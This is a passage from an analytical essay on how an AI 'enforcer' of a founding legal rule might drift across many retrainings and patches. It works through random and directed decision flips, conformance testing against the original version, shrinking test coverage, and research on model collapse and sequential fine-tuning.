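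Some results on successive versions also favour the defender. In two of Zhang and Yang's three upgrades, the new model was much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. In Guo's study, Opus 5.5's ranking of 99 papers correlated more strongly with those of two human reviewers (0.44) than a third human reviewer's ranking did (0.23), though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

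But Opus 5.5 was also far stricter than the human reviewers and every earlier version of Opus in the study. A model can evidently become better at judging the cases and still apply a different threshold. The review form did not define the threshold exactly, so greater ability did not help the model find it.

The more powerful models also did not always do better with Bluesky's policy. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 on a measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, below the 0.52 of Gemma 4, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Human annotators considered only 27 of these posts unsafe, so a few posts can change the scores considerably. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, they tended to rely on different parts of the policy. On insulting posts, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions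 to it. Both were following the written policy, but it was not clear enough about which part should take precedence.

None of these studies followed a yes-or-no legal rule through a series of retrained models, which would be the most direct test. Together, they suggest the defender is right about clear cases. Strong models applying a detailed rule will probably keep giving the same answer about a rotary press, however often the maintainers replace one with another. The evidence that answers stay the same is much weaker for cases the text leaves open. A better model would have more information about the news site and the history of publishing, and could produce a more persuasive argument for or against requiring a licence. But unless the founders wrote something that settles the question, an equally capable successor could give the opposite answer.

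## Whether small changes add up

If one retrained model requires a licence for the news site and its successor drops the requirement, the second change cancels the first. Over sixty years, an enforcer might be retrained once a year and patched or migrated ten times, for a total of 70 updates. Founders could ignore these updates if their effects mostly cancelled out, and could plan for them if the total effect stayed within a known limit. But the effects could also accumulate until the enforcer applied a different rule, even though each update had looked harmless.

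Nobody has followed an AI enforcer through 70 updates, so we can only calculate what would happen under simple assumptions. The rates in these calculations are invented.

### Random change

Suppose that each update flips a share *f* of yes-or-no decisions, at random and independently of all earlier flips. A second flip undoes the first, so a case still gets its founding answer if it has flipped an even number of times. The share of cases that agree with the founding version after *n* updates is then

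(1 + (1 − 2*f*)ⁿ) / 2

With *f* = 1 per cent and *n* = 70, agreement is about 62 per cent. There have been 70 flips for every 100 cases but only 38 cases have changed, so some flips have cancelled out. This cancelling does not preserve the rule, because agreement keeps falling towards 50 per cent, the level that tossing a coin for each case would give. With *f* = 5 per cent, the limit on unintended changes that Usama and Qadir could certify, agreement falls to 61 per cent after only 14 updates.

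If updates flip decisions at random, the share of applications approved also changes, unless the enforcer began by approving half. If it began by approving 90 per cent, there are at first nine times as many approvals to flip as refusals, so the approval rate falls. After 70 updates it is only about 60 per cent.

The doubtful assumption is that every case is equally likely to flip. If 95 cases in 100 are so clear that they never flip, and each of the other five has a 20 per cent chance of flipping at every update, the average is still 1 per cent per update, but agreement after 70 updates is 97.5 per cent. Nearly all of the loss happens in the first five updates, although the five unclear cases keep flipping after that.

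An average flip rate of 1 per cent could therefore mean that a rule is largely intact or that it is mostly gone. To find out which, maintainers need to record which cases flip at each update as well as how many. Evidence that strong models agree on clear cases makes the second calculation more realistic, though the few unclear cases may include those founders would care about most, such as the news site.

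### Directed change

Flips are not random if people complain about some errors and not others. Suppose an enforcer wrongly refuses 100 licences a year and wrongly approves another 100. Applicants appeal against wrongful refusals, but nobody appeals against a licence they should not have received. If each of ten patches removes a tenth of the remaining wrongful refusals and changes nothing else, their number falls to

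100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35

while all 100 wrongful approvals remain.

Every patch corrected real errors, and the total fell from 200 to 135. But wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals balanced at the start, so the enforcer issued the right number of licences, and now it issues 65 too many every year. This should please founders who want the text applied correctly, but those who wanted to limit the number of publishers now have a laxer rule than they began with. The enforcer could also end up issuing too few licences, if inspectors report unlicensed publishers more persistently than applicants appeal. Maintainers could reduce the problem by checking a random sample of approvals and refusals instead of waiting for complaints.

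Retraining can push decisions in one direction even if nobody complains. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that when a model's outputs become later training data, the growth of bias depends on whether those outputs behave like samples from the original data. Suppose the founders required a licence in 70 per cent of a group of borderline cases, and the model cannot tell these cases apart. If it required a licence in 70 per cent of them, it would pass on the founders' proportions, but if it always gave the likelier answer, it would require a licence every time, and its successor would learn that there had never been any exceptions. An enforcer has good reason to always give the likelier answer, since a legal system should treat indistinguishable cases alike.

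People also adapt to the decisions, as the pamphleteer did when he bought five slow printers. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) simulated people who changed their circumstances just enough for a classifier to accept them. After repeated retraining on the altered population, some classifiers gave nearly 25 per cent of individuals a different result from the one their original versions gave. Accuracy fell most when the two groups overlapped from the start or the first classifier was weak.

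The few series of real models are too short to show which pattern is more common. In Guo's study of conference papers, successive versions of Claude Opus mostly moved in one direction, towards rejection. In Sunkavalli's essay marking, Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher, so the second change more than cancelled the first. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four families of models. Harmful prompts succeeded more often with later GPT and Claude models and less often with later Pixtral and Qwen models.

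### Comparing each version with the original

Maintainers can limit accumulated change by comparing each new version with the founding version rather than with its predecessor. Suppose they run a conformance test before each update and reject any version that disagrees with its predecessor on more than 1 per cent of the test cases. Each update could flip a different 1 per cent, so after 70 updates the enforcer could differ from the founding version on up to 70 per cent of the cases even though every update passed. If the maintainers apply the same limit to differences from the founding version, the difference on those cases never exceeds 1 per cent, however many updates there are.

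Seventy per cent is a worst case, and random flips would produce about 38 per cent. But comparing with the reference version takes hardly any more work, so there is little reason to accept the risk.

A 1 per cent tolerance can still be too generous if all the permitted flips affect one kind of case. If 80 of 10,000 test cases are about newspapers, an update that reversed every newspaper decision and nothing else would pass. Founders would need to set separate limits for the kinds of case they care about.

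A model can change a lot over a few rounds of training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on medical, then legal, then programming material. None of the three rounds was meant to affect safety, but the model's safety score, which combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6.

With their own method, the score ended at 85.2. The method steers training away from the directions in the model's weights that matter most for safety. After each round, it also compares the model's refusal rate with the original's and retrains the model if the rate has fallen by more than 5 per cent. Retraining was needed in only 3 of 15 rounds, so most of the benefit probably came from the constraints on training. The score still fell by about 7 per cent, perhaps because the check covered only refusals.

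Preventing changes in one kind of decision can change another kind. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) largely prevented a similar loss of safety in two small models with distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Attacks succeeded 5.4 percentage points less often on average, but the models also refused harmless requests 5.1 points more often. An internal signal associated with refusals did not reliably indicate whether a model stayed safe, which suggests that maintainers should compare models' decisions rather than rely on inspecting their internals.

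### Tests that cover fewer and fewer cases

Comparing the enforcer with its founding version controls change only in the kinds of case tested. Suppose that new kinds of case replace 2 per cent of the case mix every year, and that all existing kinds are equally likely to disappear. After *t* years, the founding tests cover a share of 0.98ᵗ of the cases that reach the enforcer, which is 82 per cent after ten years and about 36 per cent after fifty. In year 50, the enforcer could agree with the founding version on 99 per cent of the test cases even though nearly two-thirds of the cases it was deciding were of kinds on which nobody had tested it.

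Real turnover would be less even. Rotary presses might make up most of the cases for decades, until the web replaced half of them in ten years.

Maintainers can add new cases to the test as they arise, but once the founders are dead, the required answers have to come from a restarted judge or living officials. Later versions have to match the answer to each added case, so the treatment of the news site would stop drifting in the year somebody added it to the test. The test would gradually become a collection of decisions from different years, and the founders' own decisions would make up a shrinking share of it.

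### Models trained on earlier models' output

If an enforcer is retrained on its past decisions, each new model would also learn its predecessor's mistakes. Those decisions are the obvious training material because there are millions of them and they are already in the right format.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. Later models were worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model kept writing about churches, but the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

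Rare things disappear first in this process, which the researchers call model collapse. If one case in 10,000 involves a hand press and the training set has 10,000 randomly chosen cases, there is a 37 per cent chance that the set contains no hand press. The next model cannot learn about hand presses from that set, and its output will probably not mention them. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into every generation's training data, the models degraded only slightly.

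Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept all the earlier data. They analysed a chain of simple linear models. If each round's output replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error. If the output is added to everything that came before, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much. With the first round's error as the unit, the total after 70 rounds is 70 with replacement. With accumulation it is at most

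1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/70² ≈ 1.63

and it can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64.

In experiments with small language models, error rose when new data replaced the old but not when the data accumulated. With one kind of image generator, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the later models no longer seemed to draw details such as glasses. Models can therefore lose rare features even when error is bounded.

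According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that adding to the original data instead of discarding it keeps the error bounded. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both can be true, because a model can stop benefiting from extra data without getting worse every round. Forgetting can also be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that in simple models the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. At that rate, a kind of press with 100 founding cases would last about twenty times as long as one with five.

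When eight larger language models trained on their own output in *Break Step* (2026), five drifted slowly and three lost coherence within three generations. Starting each generation of one slow model from the base model instead of the previous generation made no difference on two measures, so the errors must have passed through the training data. If the same holds for an enforcer, retraining it from the founders' stored weights will not prevent drift when the training data consists of later versions' decisions.

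The training method may also matter. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) offers a proof that a model's language can drift only so far when it learns from examples, but without limit when it learns by trial and error from automatically checked answers. Models trained this way from different seeds also became less legible to one another. These results concern language, not decisions, but an enforcer trained by trial and error might write reasons that its successors could not follow.

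### How closely an enforcer resembles these models

Most of these experiments recycle text, whereas an enforcer would receive new reports from real inspectors every year and only its decisions would be recycled. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) come closer to this in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They trained a chain of classifiers to identify whether the digit in an image was below five. Each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels, while the images came from a generator that stayed the same throughout. Accuracy fell by 10–15 per cent over 40 generations.

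However, each classifier was nearly 100 per cent accurate when measured against its predecessor's labels. The formula for random change shows how such small differences can add up. If each generation flips only 0.3 per cent of decisions, about 11 per cent differ from the original after 40 generations. Mixing in an equal amount of original data made the classifiers much more accurate.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports another case in which a common measure hid the change. The researchers trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies it had completed itself. Its prediction error fell from 16.1 to 10.6, but a measure of how unequally it recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4. They calculated the prediction error on each round's own training text, so it could not reveal a departure from the original. Scores on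 a test of general knowledge did reveal a problem, falling from 42 to 32 per cent. With another way of generating the biographies, the inequality rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting level.

An enforcer's maintainers would have some advantages over these researchers. They could store every founding decision at almost no cost and include all of them in each retraining. Appeals would correct some mistakes before the next model learned them, and the models would presumably be far more capable than those in the experiments.

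They would have difficulty with new kinds of cases. Wyllie and colleagues could mix in correct labels because every digit has one, but the founders made no decisions about websites. The oldest decisions about websites would come from a later model or from officials of the time, and keeping them in the training data would hold the enforcer close to what that model or those officials had decided.
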